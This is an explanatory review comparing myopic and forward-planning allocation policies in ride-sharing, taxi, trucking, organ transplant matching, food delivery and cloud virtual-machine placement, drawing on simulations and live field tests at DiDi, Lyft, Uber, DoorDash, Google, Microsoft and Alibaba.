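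This is close to the policy of Besbes and colleagues, which also averages hindsight totals over simulated futures. Here the ten futures differ only in how much travellers value their outings. The feasible plans are the same in all ten, so the computer can reuse the diagram and change only its numbers.

The number of optimisations grows quickly with the number of travellers. If ten travellers have three possible moves each, there are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations of moves, and evaluating each one against ten possible futures takes 590,490 optimisations for a single step. A shortcut that decides for one traveller at a time needs only 10 × 3 × 10 = 300 optimisations.

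### Welfare, refusals and running time

As the number of agents grew and they interfered with each other, first-come-first-served fell further below the hindsight optimum. The myopic optimiser did better, and the planner came close to the optimum. The shortcut barely reduced the planner's welfare, but it lowered the myopic optimiser's welfare nearly to that of first-come-first-served.

The planner did well partly because it refused some travellers to keep places for more valuable requests. At moderate numbers of agents (20 to 25 with 10% tourists, 15 to 20 with 20% tourists), it refused more travellers than the myopic optimiser did. Serving more travellers did not always produce more welfare. With 20% tourists, the myopic optimiser refused more travellers than first-come-first-served but still achieved higher welfare.

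In the largest settings, the operators refused more than 40% of requests. Hayakawa and Hato concede that this would be too high for recorded taxi demand, but they want demand to include people who currently don't ask for a ride because they expect to arrive late. Policies differ most when resources are scarce, so a service that refuses few people would gain less from planning than their town does.

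The planner's running time rose with the number of agents, while the myopic optimiser's stayed low. Keeping only the best few combinations of plans reduces the work. If the myopic optimiser keeps only one, it is the same as first-come-first-served. It did nearly as well with ten combinations as with no limit. With 10% tourists, three were enough to beat first-come-first-served. The planner still lost some welfare with ten, probably because its combinations also have to cover travellers who have not yet booked.

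The tests with 50 to 250 agents used only the myopic optimiser with the shortcut, on the same network with capacities scaled up in proportion. It produced 2% to 3% more welfare than first-come-first-served when it kept up to 10,000 combinations, and 2% to 5% more without a limit. With 250 agents, it needed a lot of memory and took 1,500 seconds, or about three minutes for each of the eight steps, which is too slow for a service that has to answer within seconds. The exact myopic optimiser might have gained more, since the shortcut removed most of its advantage in the smaller tests.

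In another test, half of the tourists who reached B began to value C three times as much and could stay out two steps longer. None of the operators foresaw this. The myopic optimiser with the shortcut beat first-come-first-served by a wider margin than when plans stayed fixed, because it decides again at every step and can use the extra time.

### The advice about clubs and cities

Hayakawa and Hato recommend the planner for a small, known group, such as the members of a car-sharing club, because the club can learn its members' daily routines and has time to compute. They recommend the myopic optimiser for a large anonymous public, such as the users of shared taxis in a big city, because a city service has neither advantage.

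The simulations support the point about computing time, but they assume the point about forecasting. The planner was given exactly when and where each future traveller would want to travel, and their deadlines. Only the values were uncertain, and the planner was given their true distribution. In a real club, some members would stay at home and others would book at unusual times.

The method can handle such surprises by replacing the expected plans in the diagram with the actual ones, but it never had to in the tests. Each replacement takes computing time while travellers wait, so the planner probably achieves higher welfare and runs faster here than it would in practice.

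A club's total demand can also be harder to predict than a city's. If 40 members each travel independently with probability 1/2 on a given day, the expected number of travelers is 20, with a standard deviation of about 3, or 16% of the mean. With 40,000 users, the expected number is 20,000 and the standard deviation is 100, or 0.5% of the mean. The club operator may know each member better, but the proofs for random demand show that a good plan often needs only the totals.

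The planner never ran with more than 40 agents, so the tests do not measure how much a city operator loses by staying myopic. When Mo and colleagues replayed New York taxi requests, their policy earned at least 6.5% more than accepting every feasible ride, which suggests the loss can be large. The advice is reasonable as a choice between these two programs, but a large operator can use planning methods that take less computation than searching every combination.

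### Manhattan taxis with a 15-second limit

Bertsimas, Jaillet and Martin (2019), in *Online Vehicle Routing*, simulated a taxi company that recalculates its plan every 30 seconds. The company is myopic in the broad sense because it plans only for customers who have already asked for a ride, though advance bookings give it a lookahead window.

They first measured the most an operator could gain over the greedy rule. In an invented city with 192 junctions, 20 taxis served one hour of requests, with each taxi taking at most three or four customers. The greedy rule takes customers in order of pick-up time and sends each the closest available taxi. An exact solver finds the hindsight optimum. The table shows how much more profit the optimum gave than the greedy rule, for different limits on how long customers would wait.

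| Customers in the hour | 1-minute window | 3-minute window | 6-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 70 | 8.2% | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| 140 | 15.9% | 14.1% | 19.9% |

No forecast could add more than these percentages to greedy's profit. With 40 customers, the taxis are idle about half the time, and even perfect foresight adds less than 2%. A company with this pattern of demand could use greedy on quiet nights and spend computing time on planning ahead only during busy hours.

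The exact solver's running time grows exponentially with the number of customers and the length of the time window. In an hour, a typical laptop can handle only about 150 customers with five-minute windows. The Manhattan data contain 26,109 yellow-cab rides from 90 minutes on one Friday in April 2016. Bertsimas and colleagues rebuilt the street network, with 4,324 intersections, and estimated travel times from the same rides. At each recalculation, the operator has to choose values for more than ten million yes-or-no variables within 15 seconds, so that there is time to send the drivers their instructions.

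They reduce the problem in two ways. The first keeps, for each customer, only the K best options for where the taxi comes from and the K best for where it goes next, ranked by the time it would spend empty or waiting. The second, an algorithm called local backbone, uses the fact that the problem is easy when every pick-up time is fixed. It picks random times within the customers' windows, solves the easy problem, and records which options the solution uses. After several rounds, it gives the exact solver only the recorded options, then starts again from the improved plan.

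The next table shows the gain over greedy for one recalculation with 2,700 taxis and more than 6,000 customers. Each method had five minutes, and the figures are averages over five random versions.

| Options kept (K) | Exact solver alone | Local backbone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5.1% | −5.7% |
| 4 | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| 8 | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| 20 | 2.3% | 9.1% |

With K = 2, the exact solver found the best plan available to it, but it had so few options that greedy did better. With K = 20, much better plans were available, but the solver ran out of time before finding them. A standard method that improves a greedy plan by small changes gained 4.0%, and local backbone gained more than twice as much.

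Five minutes is 20 times the 15-second limit in live use. Bertsimas and colleagues allowed the extra time because each method started from scratch, whereas a live operator can begin with its plan from 30 seconds earlier. Updating the previous problem takes one or two seconds, while building a new one takes 10 to 40. They report that the algorithm also outperforms the usual methods under the 15-second limit.

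The researchers set the number of taxis so that greedy could serve only 80% of customers, because optimisation is most useful when taxis are scarce. The records include pick-up times but not booking times, so they drew booking times at random, on average 15 minutes before pick-up. They also assumed that the company knows travel times in advance. A company whose customers book at the last minute can't plan as far ahead, and its traffic forecasts will sometimes be wrong.

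### Learning the values beforehand

The taxi company does its heavy computing while customers wait. An operator can instead do most of it in advance by estimating what each resource will be worth later. It then solves the same problem as a myopic operator, with those estimates added.

*The Optimizing-Simulator* (Powell, 2005) describes how to obtain such estimates for a fleet of trucks. The computer simulates the fleet many times. After each run, it works out how much more the fleet would have earned with one extra truck at a given place and time, and moves its estimate part of the way towards that figure. If the estimate for Chicago at noon is 400 and the new figure is 600, a step of 0.1 raises the estimate to 420.

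Suppose a truck can take a load to Chicago that pays 500 or a load to a small town that pays 700, and a truck's estimated future value is 420 in Chicago and 100 in the small town. A myopic dispatcher takes the small-town load. A dispatcher who adds the estimates takes the Chicago load, because 500 + 420 = 920 is more than 700 + 100 = 800. With simple estimates like these, the problem for a whole fleet is still a linear programme, as it was for the myopic dispatcher, and the extra computing happens beforehand.

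Learned estimates are approximations, and when demand is random, nobody knows the online optimum for a large fleet to compare them with. Powell therefore reports tests on problems with no randomness, where a standard solver can find the optimum. The learned policy earned at least 99.99% of the optimum with 20, 40 and 80 locations, though it might fall further short when demand is random.

In tests with random demand, Powell compared learned values with a method that replans at each step, treating a single demand forecast as certain. He measured both as a share of the best result possible in hindsight, and the learned values did significantly better. He adds that the tests are not conclusive for every type of problem.

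### Parcels, kidneys and hearts

An online retailer with several warehouses must choose which warehouse ships each order. The myopic choice is the one with the lowest shipping cost. Acimovic and Graves (2015), in *Making Better Fulfillment Decisions on the Fly in an Online Retail Environment*, worked with such a retailer and added to this cost an estimate of the future shipping cost each choice causes. The estimates come from a linear programme that matches stock to expected demand.

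Suppose shipping an item costs $5 from the eastern warehouse and $6 from the western one. Few items are left in the east, so using one there adds an expected $3 to the cost of later orders, while using one in the west adds $1. The totals are $8 and $7, so the retailer ships from the west.

On the retailer's data, this rule closed 36% of the gap between the myopic choice and perfect foresight. It reduced shipping costs by about 1%, so perfect foresight would have saved a little under 3%. A separate summary by Acimovic gives the rule's saving as 0.5%. For a company that spends $500 million a year on shipping, a saving of 1% would be worth $5 million a year and 0.5% would be worth $2.5 million, both far more than it costs to solve a linear programme. After a successful pilot, the retailer began using a version of the rule for every order in North America.

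*Dynamic Matching via Weighted Myopia with Application to Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2012) gives each patient-donor pair a number, its potential, for how useful it is likely to be in later matches. Each matching round maximises the number of transplants minus the total potential of the pairs used. Suppose the potential is 0.6 for a pair with a widely compatible donor, 0.3 for an average pair and 0 for a hard-to-match pair. Swapping the first pair with the hard-to-match pair scores 2 − 0.6 − 0 = 1.4, while swapping it with an average pair scores 2 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.1. The first swap scores higher, so the method favours using the widely compatible donor for a patient who would otherwise have few chances.

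In experiments, using potentials matched more patients than the usual practice of matching as many as possible in each round. Because the programme learns the potentials in advance, it can handle exchanges orders of magnitude larger than the earlier non-myopic method, which simulated possible futures at every round and became too slow as exchanges grew.

The result is compatible with Ashlagi and colleagues' finding that greedy matching is close to optimal in large exchanges. They consider only swaps between two pairs. Dickerson and colleagues also allow longer cycles, and chains that start with a donor who has no patient, and these more complicated exchanges give an operator more to plan.

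Results proved for large markets can also be far from what happens in a real exchange. In the registry data that Ashlagi and colleagues replayed, greedy matching produced only 1.6% more transplants than monthly batching, or 1.8% more in the journal version. This is well below the 4.2% loss from monthly batching that their large-market formula gives when agents leave after a year on average. Exchanges in Canada, Australia and the Netherlands match every three or four months, for which the same formula gives losses of 12.5% to 16.7%, but these figures are unlikely to hold exactly in a small exchange.

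Hearts from deceased donors are a harder case, because surgeons have to transplant them within hours. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) replayed US transplant records in *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation*. Their example has two patients, one with blood type AB and one with type O. A type O heart arrives, which either patient can use, and it would benefit the AB patient slightly more. The next heart is type A, which only the AB patient can use. The myopic rule gives the first heart to the AB patient and has to discard the second, for a total benefit of 10. Giving the first heart to the type O patient and the second to the AB patient yields 19.

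The method first finds the best allocation of past hearts in hindsight. It then trains a model to assign potentials to patients so that a simple rule, which scores each transplant by its benefit minus the patient's potential, makes similar choices. A model trained on a single history could learn which hearts arrived on which dates, so the method also trains it on versions of that history with shuffled arrival times. Most of the computing happens before any new heart arrives.

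Welfare here is the number of years of life that transplants add. The best policy achieved 95% of the hindsight optimum, so better forecasts or more computing could add at most about 5% to its total. It did considerably better than both the current US rules, which sort patients into six tiers, and the proposed replacement, which gives each patient a weighted score.

Part of the gain over the current rules may come from a change of objective rather than from planning, since the tiers rank patients by urgency and the new policy aims at years of life gained. A myopic rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years is a better baseline for measuring the value of planning. Zilberstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which even simple potentials outperformed myopic rules for hearts.

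The years gained are also partly predictions, because when the policy gives a heart to someone who did not receive it in reality, nobody knows how long that patient would have lived with it. If the survival model is too optimistic about some group of patients, the simulation will count years that those patients would not have lived.

### When people do not follow the plan

Most of these simulations assume that everyone does what the operator decides, but real drivers turn down loads and dispatchers overrule the computer. *On the Value of Optimal Myopic Solutions for Dynamic Routing and Scheduling* (2000), by Powell and co-authors, simulates a trucking company with uncertain demand and travel times, whose staff do not follow all of the model's recommendations. It compares the best possible assignment of trucks to known loads with various simpler, greedy assignments, so all the policies are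 myopic.

When uncertainty was fairly high, the best assignment did only slightly better than the greedy ones. One simpler rule beat it under a wide range of conditions.

An example shows how this can happen. Two trucks and two loads have these profits:

| | Load A | Load B |
|---|---|---|
| Truck 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Truck 2 | 8 | 4 |

Greedy makes the most profitable match first, giving load A to truck 1 for a profit of 10, and then gives load B to truck 2 for 4, a total of 14. The best assignment gives load B to truck 1 for 7 and load A to truck 2 for 8, a total of 15. Now suppose that truck 1 leaves and the driver of truck 2 then accepts with probability q. The best assignment earns 7 + 8q on average and greedy earns 10 + 4q, so greedy is better if q is below 0.75. The best assignment gives up 3 on truck 1 to gain 4 on truck 2, but only gets that gain if the second driver accepts.

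The same problem affects plans that use forecasts. An operator who holds back a truck for a later load loses the early profit for certain, and gains nothing if the driver then refuses the later load. A simulation that assumes drivers accept every load would overstate the value of planning for a company whose drivers can refuse.

*FutureMatch* notes, from experience with a large national kidney exchange, that many planned transplants never reach surgery. Suppose each planned transplant has an independent 30% chance of falling through, and a swap goes ahead only if all its transplants can. A two-way swap then yields 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 transplants on average, and a three-way swap yields 3 × 0.7³ = 1.03. A simulation that counts planned transplants would score the three-way swap 50% higher, although it yields only 5% more transplants on average. The results might therefore favor waiting for a third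 pair when an immediate two-way swap would be better for the patients.

Taxi data record the rides that took place but leave out people who gave up waiting or never tried to get a taxi. A simulation that replays these data therefore underestimates how scarce taxis were, and may underestimate the value of saving them for better requests. Its customers also keep behaving as they did under the old policy, whereas real riders would respond to a new one, for instance by booking earlier once they learned that the company favoured early bookings.

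A simulator can also give the planner information that no real operator has. US military analysts have used both optimisation models and a rule-based simulator to plan cargo flights. According to Powell, practitioners' most common criticism of the optimisation models is that they use information about later events that would not be available in practice. The rule-based simulator avoids this, but it assigns the first available aircraft that can do the job, without considering how far away it is. Comparing the two would show a large gap in favour of optimisation, partly because the optimisation model uses information about the future and partly because the simulator's rule is crude.

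## Field experiments and systems in use

The best-documented live tests come from ride-hailing companies, which added planning to the myopic matching programs they already used. In these tests, real drivers can refuse trips and real riders can give up waiting, so a company does not have to guess how they would behave. But it cannot run two policies in the same city at the same time without one affecting the other, and it usually reports its own business measures instead of welfare.

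### Adding the destination to the match

DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, at first broadcast each request to all free drivers within a set radius, and the first to accept got the trip. It later switched to batching. Every few seconds, a program collects the open requests and free drivers, gives each possible pair a weight, and picks the set of pairs with the highest total weight. *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes the basic version, where the weight is minus the pickup distance. DiDi did not use the fare as the weight because, when requests outnumber drivers, the program would send drivers on long pickups for expensive trips and repeatedly pass over short trips.

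Batching alone improves on sending the nearest driver. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, give an example from Lyft, a US company. Rider 1 asks for a car at 6:00 and is three minutes from driver A and two from driver B. Rider 2 asks at 6:01 and is ten minutes from A and five from B. An operator who answers at once sends B to rider 1 and then has only A for rider 2, so the drivers spend 12 minutes in total getting to the riders. An operator who decides both requests together sends A to rider 1 and B to rider 2, which takes 8 minutes in total. Lyft's real batches last only a few seconds, because riders dislike waiting for an answer.

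A batched matcher is still myopic, since it ignores where each trip leaves the driver. To plan ahead, the company only has to change the weight:

weight = fare + γ^T × V(destination, arrival time) − V(driver's location, now).

The value function V gives the amount an average driver at a given place and time can expect to earn in the rest of the day. T is the combined time of the pickup and trip, and γ, which is slightly below 1, discounts later income. DiDi discounts the fare in a similar way, so a long pickup lowers the weight.

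Suppose a driver can expect to earn 80 from the current location, and two riders are waiting. Discounting matters little here, so the example sets γ to 1.

| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pickup distance | 1 km | 2 km |
| Fare | 15 | 12 |
| Destination | Quiet suburb | City centre |
| Value of the destination on arrival | 70 | 85 |
| Weight | 15 + 70 − 80 = 5 | 12 + 85 − 80 = 17 |

Rider 1 is closer and pays more, so a matcher that uses either distance or fare chooses rider 1. With the new weight, the matcher chooses rider 2. The formula is the opportunity-cost test in another form. Taking rider 1 costs the driver 80 − 70 = 10 in later income, which leaves 5 of the fare. Taking rider 2 raises later income by 5, because the driver ends up in a better place.

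The last term, the driver's present value, affects the result only if some drivers stay idle. Suppose rider 1 is the only rider, and a second driver is equally close but can expect only 60 from where they are. The second driver's weight is 15 + 70 − 60 = 25, so the matcher sends that driver and keeps the first one in the busier area. Qin and colleagues add that this is fairer, because the drivers with the worst prospects get work first.

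### Why the live computation stays cheap

DiDi divides each city into hexagons and each day into intervals of a few minutes, and stores one value for each combination. A program updates these values one trip at a time from past records, for example those of a month. Suppose the value for a hexagon at 9:00 is 80, and a driver there took a trip that paid 20 and ended at a place and time valued at 66. The new estimate from that trip is 20 + 66 = 86, and the program moves the stored value part of the way towards it, as Powell's simulation does for trucks. The program also processes periods when drivers had no passenger. These earn nothing, so they lower the values of places where drivers tend to wait.

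As with the trucks, the learning happens beforehand. During live matching, the program only looks up two numbers for each pair and solves the same assignment problem as the myopic matcher, so it takes about as long to run. A planner that simulated possible futures for every combination of matches would be very unlikely to finish within a batch, which lasts two seconds in DiDi's later system.

The shortcut can be inaccurate because it values each driver separately. Suppose the entry for a railway station is 90 because few drivers went there in the past. If the matcher now sends fifty drivers there, they will not all earn 90. DiDi corrects for this by relearning the values from new trips, which reflect the changed matching. Qin and colleagues say DiDi can do this every few days or weeks.

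Old records were less useful to Lyft, which started its project in early 2020, when the pandemic cut demand sharply. Drivers and riders later came back at different speeds in different places. Its program therefore updates the values continuously from the latest matches. In Miami, the values were similar to the previous week's until New Year's Eve, rose as demand grew and drivers became scarce, and were similar again a few days later. Updating live requires a system that can read and change a very large number of values every second.

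### Alternating policies by time slot

A ride-hailing company cannot test a matcher on a random half of its riders, as it could a new web page, because both halves share the same drivers. If the matcher plans ahead and moves drivers to places where riders will soon need them, riders in the other half also get cars sooner, and the comparison underestimates the gain.

DiDi instead switches a whole city between two policies. It divides the day into three-hour slots, alternates the policies from slot to slot, and reverses the order the next day, so that each policy runs equally often at every time of day.

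Some of the benefit still carries over from one time slot to the next. Suppose the planner runs from 6:00 to 9:00 and moves drivers towards the business district. When the myopic matcher takes over at 9:00, the drivers are already in good places, and the trips they get count towards the matcher's results. At noon the planner starts again with drivers whom the myopic matcher has left in worse places.

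At Lyft, most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch to the planner. This delay can make the measured gain much smaller than the true gain when slots are short. Suppose the whole gain comes from better-placed drivers, builds up evenly over the first 2.5 hours of a planner slot, and fades evenly over the first 2.5 hours of a myopic slot. With three-hour slots, an average of 7/12 of the full gain is present in planner slots and 5/12 in myopic slots, so the measured difference is only 1/6 of the true gain.

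| Slot length | Share of the true gain that the test measures | Slots in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 17% | 112 |
| 6 hours | 58% | 56 |
| 12 hours | 79% | 28 |
| 24 hours | 90% | 14 |

Part of the real gain probably appears immediately, so the loss in a real test should be smaller than this. Longer slots reduce the leakage but leave fewer slots to compare, and with 24-hour slots, differences between days can hide the effect of the policy.

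Lyft used slots of more than four hours and threw away the data from just before and after each switch. It paired the slots, randomly chose which of the two policies ran first in each pair, and reversed the order the following week. Testing each new version this way took much longer than Lyft's usual experiments.

### DiDi: from 0.5% to 5.3%

DiDi deployed the stored table of values in more than 20 large Chinese cities. It then replaced the table with a neural network, which can estimate values for places with few recorded trips, and tested this version in several more cities. Qin and colleagues report that total driver income, the share of requests that got a driver and the share that ended in a completed trip improved by 0.5% to 2%. DiDi rewards drivers for accepting trips, so they seldom decline one, and most of the planned matches took place.

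These percentages measure driver income against a DiDi baseline that already batched requests, so they are not the welfare gap over first-come-first-served. They exclude any earlier gains from batching, unlike comparisons with the accept-everything baseline in the New York taxi replays. Driver income also leaves out what riders gain. If a rider would have paid 30 for a ride that costs 12, the ride adds only the driver's share of the 12 to driver income. A planner could therefore raise income and lower welfare by turning away low-fare trips that riders badly need.

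Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, tested a later version outside China. The program learns its values during the day, so it relies mainly on the fare in the morning and increasingly on the destination towards the evening. It also multiplies each weight by the probability that the trip will go ahead, since a driver who sets off earns nothing if the rider cancels. The live test covered five cities over two weeks, again with three-hour slots. Simulations on DiDi's own data also exist for two of the cities.

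| City | Population | Income gain in simulation | Income gain in live test | Live change in the share of requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | 4.28% | 1.98% | 0.26% |
| II | High | 1.36% | 1.26% | 0.68% |
| IV | Medium | | 0.28% | 0.45% |
| V | Low | | −0.74% | −0.82% |
| VI | Low | | 0.15% | −1.10% |
| Average, weighted by requests | | | 1.34% | 0.42% |

In City I, the live gain was less than half the simulated gain. The live program was a limited version that had to follow business rules tuned for the old matcher, and leakage between slots probably hid some of the gain.

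Income rose three times as much as the share of completed requests did. If both policies received similar requests, about two thirds of the extra income came from higher-paying trips and about one third from serving more riders.

Income was lower with the planner than with the myopic matcher in City V. In City VI it was slightly higher, but the planner completed fewer requests. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that the myopic matcher already works well in small cities, where riders and drivers are sparse. When each rider has only one free driver nearby, there are few possible matches to choose from. The figures for these cities are also the least certain because they come from fewer requests. City VI had fewer than 200,000, while City II had about six million.

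In December 2021, DiDi made the new program its main matcher in one large city outside China. It could no longer alternate policies there, so the researchers estimated what would have happened otherwise from the city's past and from 36 cities that still used the old matcher. They found an improvement of about 5.3% in an undisclosed mixture of several performance measures, so the figure isn't comparable with the 1.34% gain in income. The researchers say that time slots usually understate long-term effects, and by the calculation above, leakage could explain a difference of this size. But the 5.3% comes from a single city over a short period, and seasonal changes may have contributed to it.

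### Lyft: over $30 million a year

Lyft tested its planner for about a month in all its regions in 2021 and launched it everywhere late that year. The share of requests for which it found no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. These are relative changes, so a 13% fall would take a no-driver share of 5% to 4.35%.

Lyft estimates that the change brings in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue from millions of additional rides, based on internal models that scale up the test results to a whole year. Lyft provides hundreds of millions of rides a year, so the number of rides probably rose by something like 1%, in line with DiDi's results. Sébastien Martin, who helped develop the program, explains in Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023) that the number of people using Lyft did not rise,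 and that the gain came from using drivers better.

The project took more than a year, which Martin calls a long time for a technology company. It also made other work at Lyft harder. A team that tests new prices, for example, wants everything else to stay the same, but the matcher now adapts to the prices. A company with a hundredth of Lyft's rides would face many of the same development costs for a gain of perhaps $300,000 a year, or less if small markets benefit as little as they did in DiDi's test.

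### Uber: a planner that falls back on the old matcher

Uber described its version in *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* (2025) and runs it in more than 400 cities. A neural network estimates the value of each place and time from completed trips and drivers' idle periods. In tests with alternating time slots in many countries, driver earnings rose by 0.52% and rider cancellations fell by 2.2%. Uber also uses the values to position self-driving cars.

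The 0.52% gain is at the bottom of DiDi's range. Uber does not say how long its slots were or how the results differed between cities, so leakage may have hidden part of the gain here too. Unlike Lyft, Uber chose not to update the values live, because unstable decisions would affect people on the road. It retrains the network every week instead.

Between training runs, Uber automatically compares the network's estimates with what drivers went on to earn, averaged for each area and time of day. If the estimates become less accurate, the matching system automatically uses them less often. Uber can set how quickly this happens.

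As the values drop out of the calculation, Uber's system goes back to a batched matcher that works without them, which is a practical version of the safeguards for imperfect forecasts. The protection is not immediate, because Uber does not learn what a driver earned after a trip until hours later. Uber lists this delay as one of the main problems still to solve.

### Food delivery in 2026

The newest trial of this kind is from DoorDash, a US food-delivery company. Its program assigns orders to couriers about three times a minute and can give one courier several orders at once, which saves the courier time but can make the food arrive later. DoorDash used to balance courier time and delivery speed with a fixed weight on fast delivery. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation*, Wu, Hou and Xie (2026) used a learned rule to multiply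 this weight by 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2 for each restaurant in every round. The rule depends on the number of outstanding orders, the supply of couriers, and how long couriers are waiting at the restaurant.

For example, suppose carrying two orders together would save the courier 5.5 minutes and delay one customer by 5 minutes. If a customer's minute normally has the same weight as a courier's, the program combines the orders. With a factor of 1.2, the delay counts as 6 minutes, so the program sends two couriers.

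DoorDash learned the rule from experiments rather than ordinary records. For two days, it tried random factors in 0.5% of its regions, choosing new regions every two hours. For another two days, it used the first version of the rule half the time and random factors the other half. Each round produced about 1.7 million records. Collecting this data led to some poor decisions in 0.5% of regions.

The live test covered about 4,000 regions for two weeks. In every two-hour slot, a random half of the regions used the learned rule and the rest kept the fixed weight.

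| Average per delivery | Fixed weight | Effect of the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Courier's time from accepting to delivering | 1,163 seconds | −1.3 seconds |
| Courier's wait at the restaurant | 277 seconds | −0.9 seconds |
| Time from order to delivery | 1,956 seconds | No significant change |

The share of deliveries that couriers carried together with other deliveries rose by 0.5 percentage points, from 47.5%. At dinner time, the share of deliveries at least 20 minutes late fell slightly.

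The saving in courier time is about 0.1%, or roughly 350 hours for every million deliveries. It is small partly because both groups used the same strong optimisation program, and the learned rule could adjust only one weight within narrow limits. Leakage is probably a smaller problem here than in ride-hailing, even with shorter slots, because an average delivery takes only 33 minutes from order to door. DoorDash had enough regions to detect a difference of one second, but an operator with twenty could not tell whether a similar rule had helped.

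### Placing virtual machines by how long they will last

In data centres, cloud providers rent out virtual machines, which are software computers that share physical servers. Providers serve nearly every request, so a better allocation policy mainly reduces the number of servers they need. Server space can be reused once a machine shuts down, but customers don't say when that will be. It therefore helps to forecast how long each machine will run, as well as who will ask next.

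*Virtual Machine Allocation with Lifetime Predictions* (Barbalho, Kovaleski and colleagues, 2023) shows why it helps to know how long each virtual machine will run. Suppose each server holds four machines. Three one-hour machines arrive, followed by one 100-hour machine, and this happens four times in quick succession. A myopic operator fills one server after another, so each of the four servers holds one 100-hour machine. After an hour, all four servers are three-quarters empty, but the operator can't switch any of them off for another 99 hours. If no more requests come, they run for 400 server-hours in total. An operator who knows the lifetimes puts the four 100-hour machines on one server and the twelve one-hour machines on the other three, which takes 100 + 3 = 103 server-hours.

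In simulations of Microsoft's Azure data centres, placing virtual machines by lifetime improved packing by 3% to 5% when the predictions were perfect. Real predictions are much worse, because half of all machines run for less than about 16 minutes while a few run for months. Methods that tried to match each machine with a server of the same expected lifetime did best with accurate predictions but lost more when the predictions were wrong. Microsoft therefore deployed a simpler method, which mainly uses the predictions to pack long-running machines more carefully. A Google paper reports that Microsoft's method achieved a 2% gain in live use. Cloud providers estimate that reducing wasted space by one percentage point saves hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

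Ling, Worah and colleagues (2024) calculate in *LAVA* that if 1% of long-running machines look short-lived at the start, a server that receives 70 supposedly short-lived machines has a better than even chance of holding a long-running one. That one machine then keeps the whole server in use until it stops.

Google's scheduler updates its predictions of how long machines will keep running whenever it considers a server for a new machine. In one group of similar machines, the average remaining time is 0.2 days for a new machine, 4 days for one that has already run for a day, and 10 days for one that has run for a week. Updating this often is practical because the prediction model is part of the scheduler itself and typically takes 9 microseconds, which is 780 times faster than Microsoft's. Even 100 new predictions for one request would add less than a millisecond.

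Google measures the result by the share of servers that are empty. It needs empty servers for very large virtual machines and for maintenance, and can otherwise put them into a low-power mode. Unlike a ride-hailing company, Google could run both policies at once by splitting the servers in a pool into two halves. In three such tests, the new policy raised the share of empty servers by 2.3, 2.7 and 9.2 percentage points. In two more pools, Google switched every server to the new policy and compared the result with a forecast from earlier data. The estimated gains were 4.9 and 6.1 points, but with wide margins of error (0.5 to 9.2 points for the first). After Google introduced the policy everywhere for one family of virtual machines, the share rose by 4 points.

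In simulations of 24 pools, Microsoft's method, which predicts lifetimes once, gained 5.0 points over Google's old scheduler. Google's method, which updates its predictions, gained 6.1 points and would have gained 9.5 with perfect predictions. Just over half of the achievable gain therefore came from having any forecast of lifetimes. Updating the forecast added 1.1 points and took almost no extra computing.

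### When the lifetimes change

Both methods sort virtual machines into fixed categories by lifetime. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DVLA*, found that these categories suit few of the server clusters at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider. If at least 95% of a cluster's virtual machines fall into the same category, the forecast doesn't help the scheduler tell them apart. This was true of nearly all clusters with Microsoft's two categories and of 85% with Google's. Of the clusters where Google's categories worked at first, they still worked in only 55% after 60 days, because customers' habits had changed.

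Alibaba's system redraws the categories for each cluster, typically about every four weeks. It also tries to keep together the machines that will run for more than a month, which make up 2.5% of requests but use 93% of the computing time. It can move badly placed machines later, during routine maintenance, although 40% of machines can't be moved.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods in simulations of 23 clusters, using Alibaba's own prediction models for every method. The table shows each method's increase in packing density over a scheduler that ignores lifetimes. Packing density is the share of processor cores in use on servers that are not empty.

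| Method | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's method, predicting once | 0.6 |
| Google's more elaborate method | 0.9 |
| Google's more elaborate method, perfect predictions | 1.4 |
| Alibaba's method | 1.5 |

On this workload, a better placement rule helped more than a perfect forecast. Alibaba's method had an advantage over the two methods from elsewhere because Alibaba developed it on its own clusters. The numbers are also not comparable with Google's, which count empty servers.

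In more than seven months of live use, the packing density of long-running machines was 1.19 points higher than Alibaba would have expected at the same level of demand. The expected density comes from how density and demand moved together before the change, rather than from servers that kept the old scheduler, so other improvements made in the same months could account for part of the gain. The share of servers that held long-running machines but used less than half of their cores for them fell from 25.3% to 21.3%.

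The forecasts take little computing time. One model needs 40 minutes of training a week on a 16-core machine, and five others need an hour a day each. Alibaba estimates that its method's 0.6-point advantage over Google's in simulation amounts to thousands of servers.
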